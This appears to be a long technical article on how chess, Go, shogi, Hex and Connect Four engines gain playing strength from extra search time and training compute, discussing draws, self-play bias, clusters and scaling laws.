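| Stockfish 5 | 150 |
| Stockfish 11 | 229 |
| Stockfish 16 | 319 |

Better software increased the maximum gain from extra computing power, which Stockfish 16 gets at very small node counts. But when an engine's rating rises faster with computing power, its gains also shrink sooner. In the Stockfish developers' tests at five seconds a game, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth about 38 Elo points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15. Gains fall below 70 points per doubling at around a million nodes per move for Stockfish 8, in a test meant to imitate old hardware, and above four million for Houdini 3.

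Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, put the current value of a doubling for top chess engines at "almost 0" but gave no data. The claim is plausible for long games from ordinary openings, but much less plausible for fast games.

### What draws do to the Elo difference

In the Fritz matches the deeper copy lost about 11% of its games at almost every depth. What changed was that games it would have won at shallow depths became draws. Draws pull the score towards one half, and Elo depends only on the score. If D is the share of games drawn and R is the number of wins per loss, the stronger player's score is

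score = ½ + ½ × (1 − D) × (R − 1)/(R + 1).

Suppose the stronger player always wins four games for each one it loses, so that R is 4:

| Draws | Wins | Losses | Score | Difference in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 241 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 65% | 108 |
| 80% | 16% | 4% | 56% | 42 |
| 95% | 4% | 1% | 51.5% | 10 |

The Elo difference shrinks from 241 points to 10 although the stronger player dominates the decisive games exactly as before.

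The same formula shows roughly how much of the measured decline comes from draws. Fritz won 4.2 games per loss in the shallowest match. If it had kept that ratio while draws rose from 30.5% to 53.1%, its gain would have fallen from 159 points to 104. It fell to 84, so draws account for about 55 of the 75 points lost and the lower ratio of wins to losses for the other 20. Draws explain more of the decline for Stockfish 11. With two threads against one, it won 1,004 games, drew 1,764 and lost 232. With 64 against 32, it won 560, drew 2,280 and lost 160. Its wins per loss fell only from 4.3 to 3.5, and the rise in draws alone would have reduced its gain from 91 points to 52, close to the actual 47.

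By contrast, Komodo 14's advantage fell considerably even among decisive games, from 5.3 wins per loss at the first doubling to 3.0 at the sixth. Different settings may explain some of the contrast. One forum member noted that Stockfish 11 had a default "contempt" setting, which makes an engine avoid draws against an opponent it assumes to be weaker, whereas Komodo's was zero.

The decline is real and not an artifact of the rating formula, because the extra draws are games in which more computing power no longer affected the result. The score, which Elo follows, is the right measure of how often a faster machine changes the outcome, and by that measure returns fell steeply. Returns fell more gently in wins per loss, which shows which copy is stronger when a game has a winner.

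### Unbalanced openings

When nearly every game is drawn, a match needs an enormous number of games to show which engine is stronger. Testers therefore start games from positions where one side has a clear advantage that is almost or only just enough to win, and each engine plays both sides of every opening. The stronger engine tends to win from the better side and draw from the worse one, scoring one and a half points out of two. The same two engines would probably draw both games from a balanced opening.

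The Stockfish developers measured the difference this makes in a large set of games between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14. They used one collection of unbalanced human openings, known as UHO, and one of ordinary three-move openings. They also gave Stockfish 14 additional time, so the results show what time was worth against an opponent that was not a copy:

| Stockfish 17's time per game | Openings | Its lead with equal time | Its lead when Stockfish 14 had eight times as long | Value of each doubling to Stockfish 14 |
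|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | unbalanced | 165 | −18 | 61 |
| 10 seconds | ordinary | 108 | −15 | 41 |
| 60 seconds | unbalanced | 164 | 46 | 39 |
| 60 seconds | ordinary | 72 | 7 | 21 |

Stockfish 17's lead at equal time shrank by a third in longer games from ordinary openings, but did not shrink in those from unbalanced openings. In the 60-second games, 62% of the paired games from ordinary openings ended level, compared with 15% from unbalanced ones. With the same engines and clock, doubling the time added 39 points on unbalanced openings and 21 on ordinary ones.

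Even with unbalanced openings, the value of a doubling fell from 61 points to 39 when the starting time went from ten seconds to sixty. In the five-second tests of a 20% time difference, where draws were less of a problem, each version gained nearly the same amount on both sets of openings.

The developers also use a measure that compares how many pairs of games the stronger engine won with how many it lost, ignoring level pairs. When both engines have 60 seconds, Stockfish 17's lead on this measure is 221 on unbalanced openings and 205 on ordinary ones, compared with Elo leads of 164 and 72 respectively. Most of the difference in Elo between the two sets of openings therefore comes from how Elo counts level pairs.

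Reports of Elo per doubling should therefore specify the openings used, and many do not. Heinz used Fritz's own balanced book. The Stockfish developers' older tests of time and threads began from ordinary eight-move openings. fastgm played Komodo 9.3 from 1,500 positions with colours reversed, but a reader of the thread complained that nobody could tell which positions they were. Kominek used Chess324, the variant with rearranged pieces, which falls between ordinary and deliberately unbalanced openings. These differences make it risky to compare the heights of the curves. The downward slope within each curve is more reliable, because the openings stay the same from one match to the next.

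### How close the engines are to perfect play

If chess is a draw, gains from self-play must shrink to nothing as an engine approaches perfect play. Kominek links this limit to the length of the game. Once two engines together make only about one mistake in a thousand moves, nearly all their games are draws, because most games end before either engine makes a mistake. Komodo 9.3's games at its fastest setting lasted about 86 moves per side, so at that rate roughly one in six would contain a mistake. Kominek argues that if chess games lasted a million moves, many more classes of player could exist above today's engines.

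Several people have tried to estimate the ceiling on these gains. A TalkChess member called Ajedrecista fitted a curve to the Komodo 9.3 results that levels off 863 points above the ten-second copy. The slowest copy in the experiment gained 766. The curve predicts 33 points for the next doubling, then 20, 11 and 7. A version without a ceiling fitted badly, overshooting the last result by almost 200 points. Still, the fit is more a description than a forecast, because Ajedrecista set the ceiling by averaging eight separate estimates, ignored the margins of error, and chose a type of curve that has to flatten.

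Kominek's own curves approach a limit near 4000, on a scale he tied to CCRL's ratings. He expects a higher limit with unbalanced openings, perhaps 4500, and a lower one on CCRL's list, where the openings are balanced. If he is right, the limit depends on the test's openings as much as on chess itself.

In *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos (2020) withdrew his earlier estimates. He had expected that a Komodo rated 3700 to 3800 on CCRL's scale would gain nothing from doubled thinking time and would draw every game against itself. By November 2020, Stockfish 12 had a blitz rating of about 3700 on eight processors and had lost only 13 of 1,390 games, which is consistent with engines being close to never losing. But Laskos no longer believed there was a general figure for "the perfect engine" or for the gain from doubling the time, because both depend on the openings, the opponents and how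 the rating formula handles draws.

His example was a complete database of chess, which nobody has built, listing the correct result of every position. An engine that consulted it would never make a theoretical mistake, but in a drawn position it might pick any of the drawing moves, including ones that let a weaker opponent off easily. An imperfect engine that sets difficult problems could beat weak opponents more often and earn a higher rating. Perfect play therefore limits what anyone can score against the perfect player, but it doesn't necessarily earn the highest rating.

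### Whether self-play exaggerates the gains

In self-play, a small advantage in search depth may look larger than it would against the varied opponents of a rating list. Two copies of an engine share an evaluation function, so they tend to agree about a position until the deeper search finds something the shallower one missed. Games between different engines also depend on differences in evaluation, and more time does not necessarily correct a mistaken evaluation of, say, a pawn structure. Heinz considered self-play the best method available but acknowledged that the size of the rating differences it produced was an unresolved question.

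Estimates that do not come from self-play are mostly lower. Those from the SSDF and CCRL lists were no higher than 60 points per doubling. *The New Chess World Champion*, written almost 18 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, reports that the accepted figure had fallen over ten years from 50 points per doubling of speed to about 30. In self-play, Komodo 9.3 gained more than 30 points from every doubling.

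The gap is hard to attribute to self-play alone, because the tests differ in other ways. Stockfish 11 gained 91 points from a second thread in ten-second games, but rating lists use longer games, where any doubling adds fewer points. Stockfish 14 gained 21 points per doubling against Stockfish 17 in the longer games from ordinary openings, whereas an older Stockfish gained 73 against itself from the same starting time. Part of that difference may come from self-play exaggerating the gains, but part must come from the newer engines' higher draw rate. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run a single engine at several time settings, both against itself and against a fixed group of unrelated engines, using the same openings throughout.

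The objection that self-play exaggerates the gains casts more doubt on their size than on their decline. If self-play doubled every figure, Komodo 9.3's true gains would fall from 72 points to about 26 instead of from 144 to 51, and the last doubling would still be worth about a third of the first. Self-play could explain the decline only if it exaggerated gains far more at short thinking times than at long ones. The games between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 are evidence against that, because a doubling was still worth less in the longer games on both sets of openings. These games were not strictly self-play, although the two versions are closely related.

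## Search experiments in Go and shogi

Go programs gain less strength from each successive doubling of computing power, although their gains are often larger than those of chess engines. Go games almost never end in a draw, because White receives compensation for moving second, called komi, which is usually 7.5 points, and the half point prevents a tied score. This suggests that draws are not the only reason gains shrink in chess.

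### Tree search before neural networks

In 2008 Don Dailey ran a scaling study on the Computer Go Server (CGOS) with MoGo, one of the best programs of its day, and the much weaker FatMan. According to Grace, MoGo started at 64 playouts per move and FatMan at 1,024, which made them similar in strength, and each further level doubled the playouts. Both gained about 100 Elo per doubling, with smaller gains at the higher levels. The study stopped at 524,288 playouts.

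Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested MoGo against copies of itself that had half as many simulations. They used both the full board, with 19 lines each way, and the small 9×9 board. The Elo formula converts their win rates as follows:

| Simulations per move | Score on 9×9 | Elo | Score on 19×19 | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
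| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, the gain from a doubling fell by more than four fifths, even though no games were drawn. Bourki and colleagues found the same pattern in Havannah, a game played on a hexagonal board. With the slower and better of their two kinds of simulation, a program using 10,000 simulations scored only 52% against one using 5,000.

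They blamed systematic errors in the simulations and tested the idea on capturing races, in which two groups of stones try to capture each other. In one position, Black had already won the race and needed to play elsewhere, which a beginner could see. MoGo chose a good move every time with 1,000 simulations but only 58% of the time with 30,000. More simulations can average out random errors, but not a bias that all the simulations share. Adding a specialised solver for capturing races improved MoGo's choices in some of these positions, but none of the modified versions beat the original in complete games.

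These results came from self-play. Baudiš and Gailly (2012), in *PACHI*, measured how much self-play exaggerates gains for their Go program Pachi. Going from one processor core to two added 380 points against the one-core copy but only 150 against Fuego, another team's program. Baudiš and Gailly called the usual practice of reporting only self-play results "rather misleading".

In the main experiment, the Go programs Pachi and Fuego played each other. Fuego always had 550,000 playouts per move, while Pachi's allowance rose from 15,625 to 8 million in nine doublings. They played 5,000 games at each setting, and a game at the highest setting lasted more than nine hours. Pachi gained about 100 Elo per doubling in the middle of the range, where the two programs had equal resources, and about 50 at the upper end, with no sign of a plateau.

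Because Pachi was about three stones stronger than Fuego with equal time, Baudiš and Gailly handicapped it by changing the komi. They ran the series with penalties of 22.5 and 50.5 points and got similar curves, separated by a roughly constant number of Elo points. The gains therefore did not fall just because Pachi was winning nearly every game at the top of the range, and the decline cannot be an artifact of self-play, since Fuego is a different program.

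### Why clusters gained less

All these figures are for longer searches on one machine. Spreading the search over several machines worked less well because they don't share one search tree in memory. Pachi's threads on a single machine do, so each thread can immediately use the others' results. With 22 cores, Pachi played as well as it would have on one core with 21.7 times as long to search.

Machines in a cluster must exchange results over a network. On ordinary Ethernet, Baudiš and Gailly got the best play by sharing statistics only for the immediate candidate moves. Each machine builds its own tree below those moves and repeats much of the others' work. To reduce the duplication, Baudiš and Gailly added a few imaginary wins to each machine's statistics, for a different set of moves on each, which steered the machines into different branches. With this technique, going from 2 machines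 to 64 added 200 Elo against Fuego, or 40 per doubling, compared with 160 Elo in total without it.

MoGo's cluster scaled better, at least on the full board. Its machines averaged their statistics for the most-visited parts of the tree several times a second. In full-board self-play, 32 machines scored 95% against one, or about 103 Elo per doubling. On the 9×9 board they scored 76%, or 40 Elo per doubling, and 32 machines barely beat 16. A cluster that shared results about three times a second won 94% of its full-board games against one whose machines pooled their results only at the end.

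The original AlphaGo also gained little from its cluster. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) notes that the distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version while using about 150 times the resources. That comes to 210 Elo over 7.2 doublings, or 29 per doubling. Only one machine held the search tree, and the graphics processors in the others only ran the neural networks. From results for a similar program, the paper estimates that the single machine could have matched the cluster with at most four times the thinking time.

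Doubling the hardware can thus help as much as doubling the thinking time, or hardly at all, depending on how well the parts share their results. This is another reason to treat ratings plotted against hardware, such as those collected by Thompson and colleagues, as a poor measure of how much search helps.

### Neural networks with and without search

A program with a neural network can play without search by choosing the move its network gives the highest probability. AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned entirely from games against itself, was rated 3,055 without search, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which used search when it beat a professional. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, a gain of 2,130 points with the same network. These two ratings do not show how much each doubling of computing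 power contributed to the gain.

KataGo, a strong open-source engine, fills in part of the curve. *Adversarial Policies* gives its strength in visits, the number of times the search has passed through the current position, including passes kept from the previous move. On a logarithmic scale of visits, the ratings of several KataGo networks form nearly straight lines, and a better network shifts the line upwards without changing its shape. The paper also gives these estimates:

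| Search per move | Gain in Elo | Doublings | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer network, 8 playouts against no search | 325 | 3 | 108 |
| Newer network, 512 playouts against 8 | 1,437 | 6 | 240 |
| Older network, 80,000 visits against 1,600 | 834 | 5.6 | 148 |

(The first row counts playing without search as a single playout.)

If the lines were perfectly straight, the last column would have the same value in every row. The figures suggest a curve that is steepest in the middle, like those Kominek found for Stockfish, but they are too rough to prove it. The last row is extrapolated from a line beyond the measured range. All the underlying ratings come from KataGo networks playing one another, which probably inflates them.

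On these estimates, KataGo's network alone plays like a weak professional, and it becomes superhuman somewhere beyond 128 playouts per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites KataGo's internal benchmarks, in which each extra thread lowers its rating by about 2 points in searches of more than 5,000 visits. A search with 64 threads is therefore about 126 points weaker than a single-threaded search of the same size. In the last row of the table, doubling the search adds more than that, so using 64 threads makes KataGo stronger overall if it makes the search twice as fast.

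*Adversarial Policies* also quotes DeepMind's ratings for a replica of AlphaZero playing Go. Raising its search from 800 simulations to 16,000 added 1,040 points, or 241 per doubling. In the same ratings, Pachi gained 638 points from ten times the simulations, or 192 per doubling. Baudiš and Gailly had measured roughly 100 per doubling for Pachi against Fuego in the middle of their range. Pachi was searching less in DeepMind's test, which would raise the gain, but the rating differences were also too large to measure precisely.

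Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, measured the effect of successive doublings of search. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, and an early version won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They had the final network play itself at settings from 800 to 25,600 playouts per move, giving one side twice as many as the other. With the larger search, White won 80% to 90% of games. Black won up to 75% with the larger search when both searches were small, but only slightly more than half when they were large.

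Tian and colleagues concluded that the program had reached a ceiling as Black but not as White. A fairer measure is the score over both colours, which chess testers use. On that measure, doubling the playouts added roughly 215 to 270 Elo at the smallest settings and 125 to 170 at the largest. Tian and colleagues also worried that giving both sides the same network might favour the side with more playouts, because its search covers every branch its opponent explores. A repeat with two different networks still gave about 200 Elo per doubling, but both networks came from the same project.

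Doubling the thinking time of the commercial engine Crazy Stone produced a similar gain. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos played its neural-network version with ten seconds per move against a copy with five. The copy with ten seconds won 58 of 80 games on a phone, a lead of 168 Elo, and 56 of 80 on a PC about ten times as fast, a lead of 147. With so few games, the margin of error on each lead is roughly 90 points, so the difference between the phone and the PC is too small to show whether returns diminish.

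### Shogi

Experiments in shogi could separate the effect of draws from the effect of the search method. The strongest shogi engines have long used alpha-beta search, as in chess, but draws are rare. AlphaZero and Elmo drew only 2 of their 100 games.

The main evidence is an experiment by Silver and colleagues, who varied the thinking time of AlphaZero and its opponents and rated each player relative to Stockfish in chess or Elmo in shogi, with the baseline engine given 40 milliseconds per move. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did in chess and more than Elmo did in shogi, although AlphaZero examined only about 40,000 shogi positions a second, compared with Elmo's 35 million. Silver and colleagues published the results only as a graph, so there is no exact gain per doubling of thinking time to compare with the figures for Go.

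The settings may also have held Elmo back. It ran on 64 threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. At ten bytes per position, that memory could hold about 100 million positions, which Elmo could examine in three seconds. An engine that has to overwrite its stored results will probably gain less from a longer search. Stockfish had the same amount of memory and searched twice as fast.

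The evidence on shogi is thin, because the comparison below relies only on DeepMind's experiment. More would most likely come from Japanese developers, who maintain YaneuraOu, the alpha-beta engine Elmo used for search in that experiment, and dlshogi, which combines a neural network with tree search. Games between shogi programs on Floodgate, a public server, could also provide data.

### Draws, search methods and room to improve

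Draws explain much of why the gains are smaller in chess than in Go. If we count only the decisive games in the chess matches of the previous section, Stockfish 11's lead from doubling its threads becomes about 255 Elo for the first doubling and 220 for the sixth, instead of 91 and 47. Fritz's lead from an extra ply becomes about 250 at six plies and 190 at twelve. These figures are close to the 125 to 270 points that ELF OpenGo gained. Leaving out draws overstates the gains in chess, because many of those draws were games in which the extra search found nothing useful. Still, the figures show that a doubling is not necessarily less powerful in chess just because it adds fewer Elo points.

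Go also has something that works like a draw. With perfect play and a fixed komi, the same colour would win every game, so two perfect players who swapped colours would each win once and have equal ratings. As engines improve, the favoured colour should win more often, and extra search should change the result less often. ELF OpenGo's results fit this pattern, because once both sides were searching deeply, doubling Black's search gave it little more than an even chance of winning. Its gains may have shrunk for the same reason as Stockfish's, even though no game was drawn. If Bourki and colleagues are right, MoGo's gains fell for a different reason, because it misread simple capturing races and so was far from perfect play.

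The effect of the search method is harder to isolate. Silver and colleagues suggest that a tree search that averages its evaluations might suit neural networks better than alpha-beta, because averaging over many positions tends to cancel the errors in a network's evaluations. Alpha-beta takes the highest or lowest score at each step, so a single large error can pass up the tree to the move the engine is considering. This would help explain why AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish and Elmo did. But AlphaZero differed from both opponents in its evaluation function as well as its search method.

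Averaging cannot cancel errors that recur throughout the search tree. ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, which are capturing sequences that beginners learn early and that can run across the whole board. Raising its search from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them. *Adversarial Policies* describes a more serious weakness in KataGo. An opponent trained to exploit KataGo eventually began to beat it even when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to surpass human professionals. Extra search raised KataGo's rating against normal opponents but left it vulnerable to this attack.

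*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) also separated the game from the search method, by running AlphaZero's kind of search in chess. It tested a small engine with a fixed network against the same opponent throughout. The engine scored 32% with 200 visits per move, 54% with 400 and 75% with 1,600. The paper estimates a gain of about 81 Elo per doubling over the better-measured part of the range. This is well below the figures for neural-network engines in Go, so the search method alone does not produce the large gains seen there. But most of the Go figures come from related programs playing one another, and Pachi's gain fell from 380 points to 150 against an unrelated opponent, so the remaining difference between the games may be small.

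How much an engine already searches matters at least as much as which game it plays. Houdini 3's gain per doubling fell from 303 points to 79 as its search grew, a larger gap than most of those between games. Gains disappear soonest in small games. In Connect 4, *AlphaViT* (2024) tested a plain Monte Carlo tree search with between 10 and 6,400 simulations per move. The search's rating rose strongly up to 1,600 simulations, but it had not risen further at 3,200 and had risen by only about 30 points at 6,400.

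### Counting levels of skill

A traditional way to compare how much room games leave for improvement is to count the classes of player between beginner and champion, where each class beats the one below by a fixed margin. The game with more classes is considered deeper. If the margin is a 75% score, each class spans 191 Elo points.

The ratings already mentioned give a rough count of classes for engines. In DeepMind's Go ratings, the AlphaZero replica with 16,000 simulations stood 3,139 points, or about 16 classes, above GNU Go, a traditional program of middling amateur strength. On CCRL's blitz list for chess, Stockfish 17.1 stood 2,783 points, or between 14 and 15 classes, above the weak engine Safrad. Go has slightly more classes, but the difference means little because the bottom of each range depends on which weak programs happened to be rated. Safrad's Lichess rating was more than 1,000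 points higher, and using it instead would remove about five classes from the chess count.

The count also depends on how many players there are between the weakest and the strongest. Tian and colleagues rated ELF OpenGo during training by playing each saved version against the previous one and adding up the rating differences. When they compared versions twice as often, the total rise was larger, even though the program and its training were the same. A game with many closely spaced engines may therefore appear deeper than one with few.

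Even a single program's estimated strength can vary by several classes. *Adversarial Policies* estimated the strength of the AlphaZero replica with 800 simulations on a list of human professionals, using different weaker programs as reference points. One estimate was 3,813, just below the world's top player, and another was 3,174, around 300th in the world, a gap of more than three classes.

In Go, strength differences could be measured in handicap stones instead, but a stone's Elo value is not fixed either. Baudiš and Gailly measured about 70 points per stone for Pachi against Fuego, compared with 100 on the European Go Federation's scale, and expected a larger value in self-play. A nine-stone gap could therefore be about three classes at 70 points per stone or nearly five at 100.

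None of these counts includes the distance from today's best engines to perfect play, which determines how much strength more computing power could add. Kominek's argument about the length of games suggests that this distance is greater in Go than in chess, since Go games typically last hundreds of moves and a single lost point can change the winner. In chess, many small mistakes leave a drawn position drawn.

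## Training computing power in engines that learn by self-play

An engine like AlphaZero uses computing power to search before every move, as any engine does, but it first has to train its network, which takes far more computing power than any single game. Researchers have measured how strength depends on this training, mostly in small games where they can also check how close the engine comes to perfect play.

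### The AlphaZero training loop

Training starts from a network with random weights, which plays almost at random, and then repeats one cycle:

1. The engine plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, guided by the network's move probabilities and its estimates of the result.
2. For every position, it records what share of the search's visits went to each move.
3. When a game ends, it labels the game's positions with the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
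4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the recorded shares and its estimates towards the results. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

Silver and colleagues express the last step as a quantity to minimise:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the share of visits that move a received, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The final term penalizes large weights.

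The cycle works because a search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. In Bertil Braun's example from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the network may favour a move that wins a pawn until the search finds a dangerous reply and shifts its visits to a safer move. Training then raises the probability the network gives the safer move, so the next search starts from a better guess. Search made Braun's final network much stronger, raising its rating from 1,658 without search to 2,456 with 100 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000.

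AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 to adjust the network. At one second per move, AlphaZero overtook Elmo in shogi after 110,000 steps, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in Go after 165,000, and Stockfish in chess after 300,000, which took four hours. Progress then slowed, with little improvement late in training.

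Self-play training is a real but narrow form of self-improvement. A better network produces better training games, but each game takes as much computation as before and the learning method does not change, so nothing in the loop reduces the computation needed for the next round of improvement.

### Hex on seven board sizes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the most complete measurements, using the game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex suits the study because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. A program called MoHex also plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so other engines can be compared with perfect play at those sizes.

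Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them on a scale where perfect play is zero Elo, using about 700 million games with a search of 64 nodes per move.

Every training run followed a rough S-shape when plotted against the logarithm of training computing: flat at first, then rising, then flat again. Taking the best rating achieved for each amount of computing gives a frontier, which was also S-shaped and had the same form on every board. Jones summarised it in three figures:

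| Feature of the frontier | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gain on the rising part | 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training computing |
| Minimum computing before any improvement over random play | 4 times more for each step in board size |
| Minimum computing for perfect play | 7 times more for each step in board size |

The boards range from 3×3 to 9×9 in six steps, so perfect play on the largest takes about 118,000 times as much training as on the smallest. Training to perfect play on 9×9 still took less than three hours on one consumer graphics card.

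The factor of 7 agrees with the fitted curve, in which each step in board size lowers the rising line by 430 Elo and a tenfold increase in computing power raises the rating by 510. The factor of 4 is less certain because, in the same fit, random play falls another 270 Elo below perfect play with each step, which implies a factor of about 2.

A gain of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training computing power is 150 per doubling, well above most figures for longer search in chess. But an engine that gained 500 points between its first and tenth hours of training would need until the hundredth hour to gain 500 more.

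Jones rounds the slope to a rule that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the games. The odds are the same in a very simple model where each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. Training in Hex might therefore work by sampling from a pool of strategies and keeping the best, though Jones says the agreement may be a coincidence.

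Jones could also predict the frontier on larger boards by fitting curves to results from smaller ones, and the predictions improved with more boards. Jones found no jumps in strength, despite having wondered whether they would occur when a network learned some key insight or when a board became large enough for such an insight to matter. But Hex has very simple rules, so other games might behave differently.

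One possible flaw was the use of Elo ratings, which are based on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. That may not hold for self-taught programs, so Jones rated every snapshot again using only games against a single top program. The results were noisier and the slope was 600 instead of 510, but the curve was still S-shaped.

### Exchanging training for search

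Jones also varied the search in trained 9×9 players from 1 to 512 nodes per move. A player given ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search to reach the same strength, for example 10 nodes per move instead of 150. This trade-off ends at one node per move, where there is no search left to remove.

Jones had expected search to need much less computing power than training for the same gain in strength, because search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position. But an engine is trained once and searches at every move, so the better use of computing power depends on how many games it will play.

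Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to remove search altogether. They trained a DeepMind chess network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on positions from 10 million human games. The network learned to predict Stockfish 16's move scores instead of learning by self-play. Stockfish had spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in those positions, which produced 15.3 billion scores. The trained network played whichever move it predicted to be best.

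The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap: people resign lost games, whereas programs play on; programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more; and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

They also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search:

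| Engine | Move probabilities only | Position estimates only | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The DeepMind network was rated 2299 in this tournament, and the Stockfish setting that had supplied its training scores 2711. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine it imitates. Self-play has no such fixed limit, because the search that supplies the targets improves along with the network. Leela's networks, which are trained by self-play, have since improved, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one that plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities.

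Search remained useful after training, since 400 simulations added at least 440 rating points to both AlphaZero and Leela. But search can't easily make up for a weak network. Braun trained a copy of the final chess network that was about one-thirteenth the size. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached a rating of 2,873, roughly the same as the full network with 1,000 searches per move.

### How large the network should be

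Extra computing power for training can go into a larger network or into more games for the same network. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, worked out the best split for two small games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and end each turn by rotating one section of the board a quarter-turn. Neumann and Gros repeated every training run six times and rated more than 2,000 computer players.

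In both games, ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of network size, provided each network trained until it stopped improving. They also rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computing, provided each amount of computing went to a network of the right size. Neumann and Gros report these slopes as exponents, which become Elo per tenfold increase when multiplied by 400:

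| Game | Elo per tenfold increase in network size | Elo per tenfold increase in training computing | Growth of the best network size per tenfold increase in training computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 352 | 220 | 4.2 times |
| Pentago | 348 | 220 | 4.3 times |
| Oware | 300 | 148 | 3.1 times |

(Oware is a board game in which players capture seeds. Its figures are less reliable because the networks had not finished improving.)

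The last column follows from the other two. In Connect Four, strength grows as N^0.88, where N is the number of parameters, and as C^0.55, where C is training computing power. For both to hold at the best size, N must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62.

Connect Four and Pentago gave nearly identical results, which is surprising because Pentago allows up to 288 moves in a position and Connect Four at most seven. In both games, the gain from training computing power was less than half of what Jones found in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It might come from the choice of game, or from Jones making the networks deeper as well as wider.

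They also found that networks keep improving long after it would have been more efficient to train a larger one. With a fixed amount of computing power, it is better to train a larger network and stop early than to train a smaller one until it levels off. If the same law holds for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind trained networks that were too small for too long, and AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have been stronger with networks up to 100 times larger, trained with the same computing power. This extrapolates a long way, from simple networks in small games to a different type of network in much larger games. A smaller network also runs faster, which matters when an engine has limited time per move.

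### Why the gains might follow a power law

Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a constant Elo gain for each tenfold increase in computing power is equivalent to a power law. Researchers have found similar laws in language models. One theory attributes these laws to Zipf's law, the observation that the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. If a network learns common things first, each increase in its size lets it learn something rarer and therefore less useful.

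Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same pattern in board positions. Every game passes through the opening positions, but the number of possible positions multiplies with each move, so most later positions are rare. AlphaZero players made their smallest errors on the most common positions, although these come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by search. When Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the players chose moves, the distribution of positions changed, and so did the gain from larger networks.

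The theory is incomplete because it predicts errors rather than ratings. In their earlier paper, Neumann and Gros tested Connect Four networks on positions with known answers and found that the size of a network's errors poorly predicted how well it played.

### KataGo's cheaper training

People have also improved the learning method. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares KataGo with ELF OpenGo. ELF's training took about 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 1.4 GPU-years on the same type of graphics card, about a fiftieth as much. In a match with equal playouts, KataGo won 239 of 400 games.

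To see where the saving came from, Wu trained shorter versions of KataGo, each with one technique removed, and estimated how much longer each took to reach the same strength:

| Technique | Training time saved, as a factor |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point of the board, and the final score | 1.65 |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Supplying Go-specific information, such as which stones a ladder can capture | 1.55 |
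| Searching most moves briefly and a random quarter of them fully | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the bad ones from the training targets | 1.25 |

The first technique helps because a win or loss alone gives the network little to learn from. If a player loses a game by misjudging one corner, the final ownership of the board shows where the mistake was.

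The six factors multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu suspects that several techniques would have saved more computing in longer runs, and that differences in engineering account for some of the rest. KataGo also began with a small network and switched to larger ones as it improved, so its early games took little computing. The fiftyfold figure is approximate, because Wu had to estimate how much computing ELF's games required.

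Such savings do not always carry over to another game. Braun tried mixing brief and full searches in chess, but it did not help. Go games are long, so finishing them quickly gives the network many more results to learn from, but chess games are shorter and the network was already learning well from their results.

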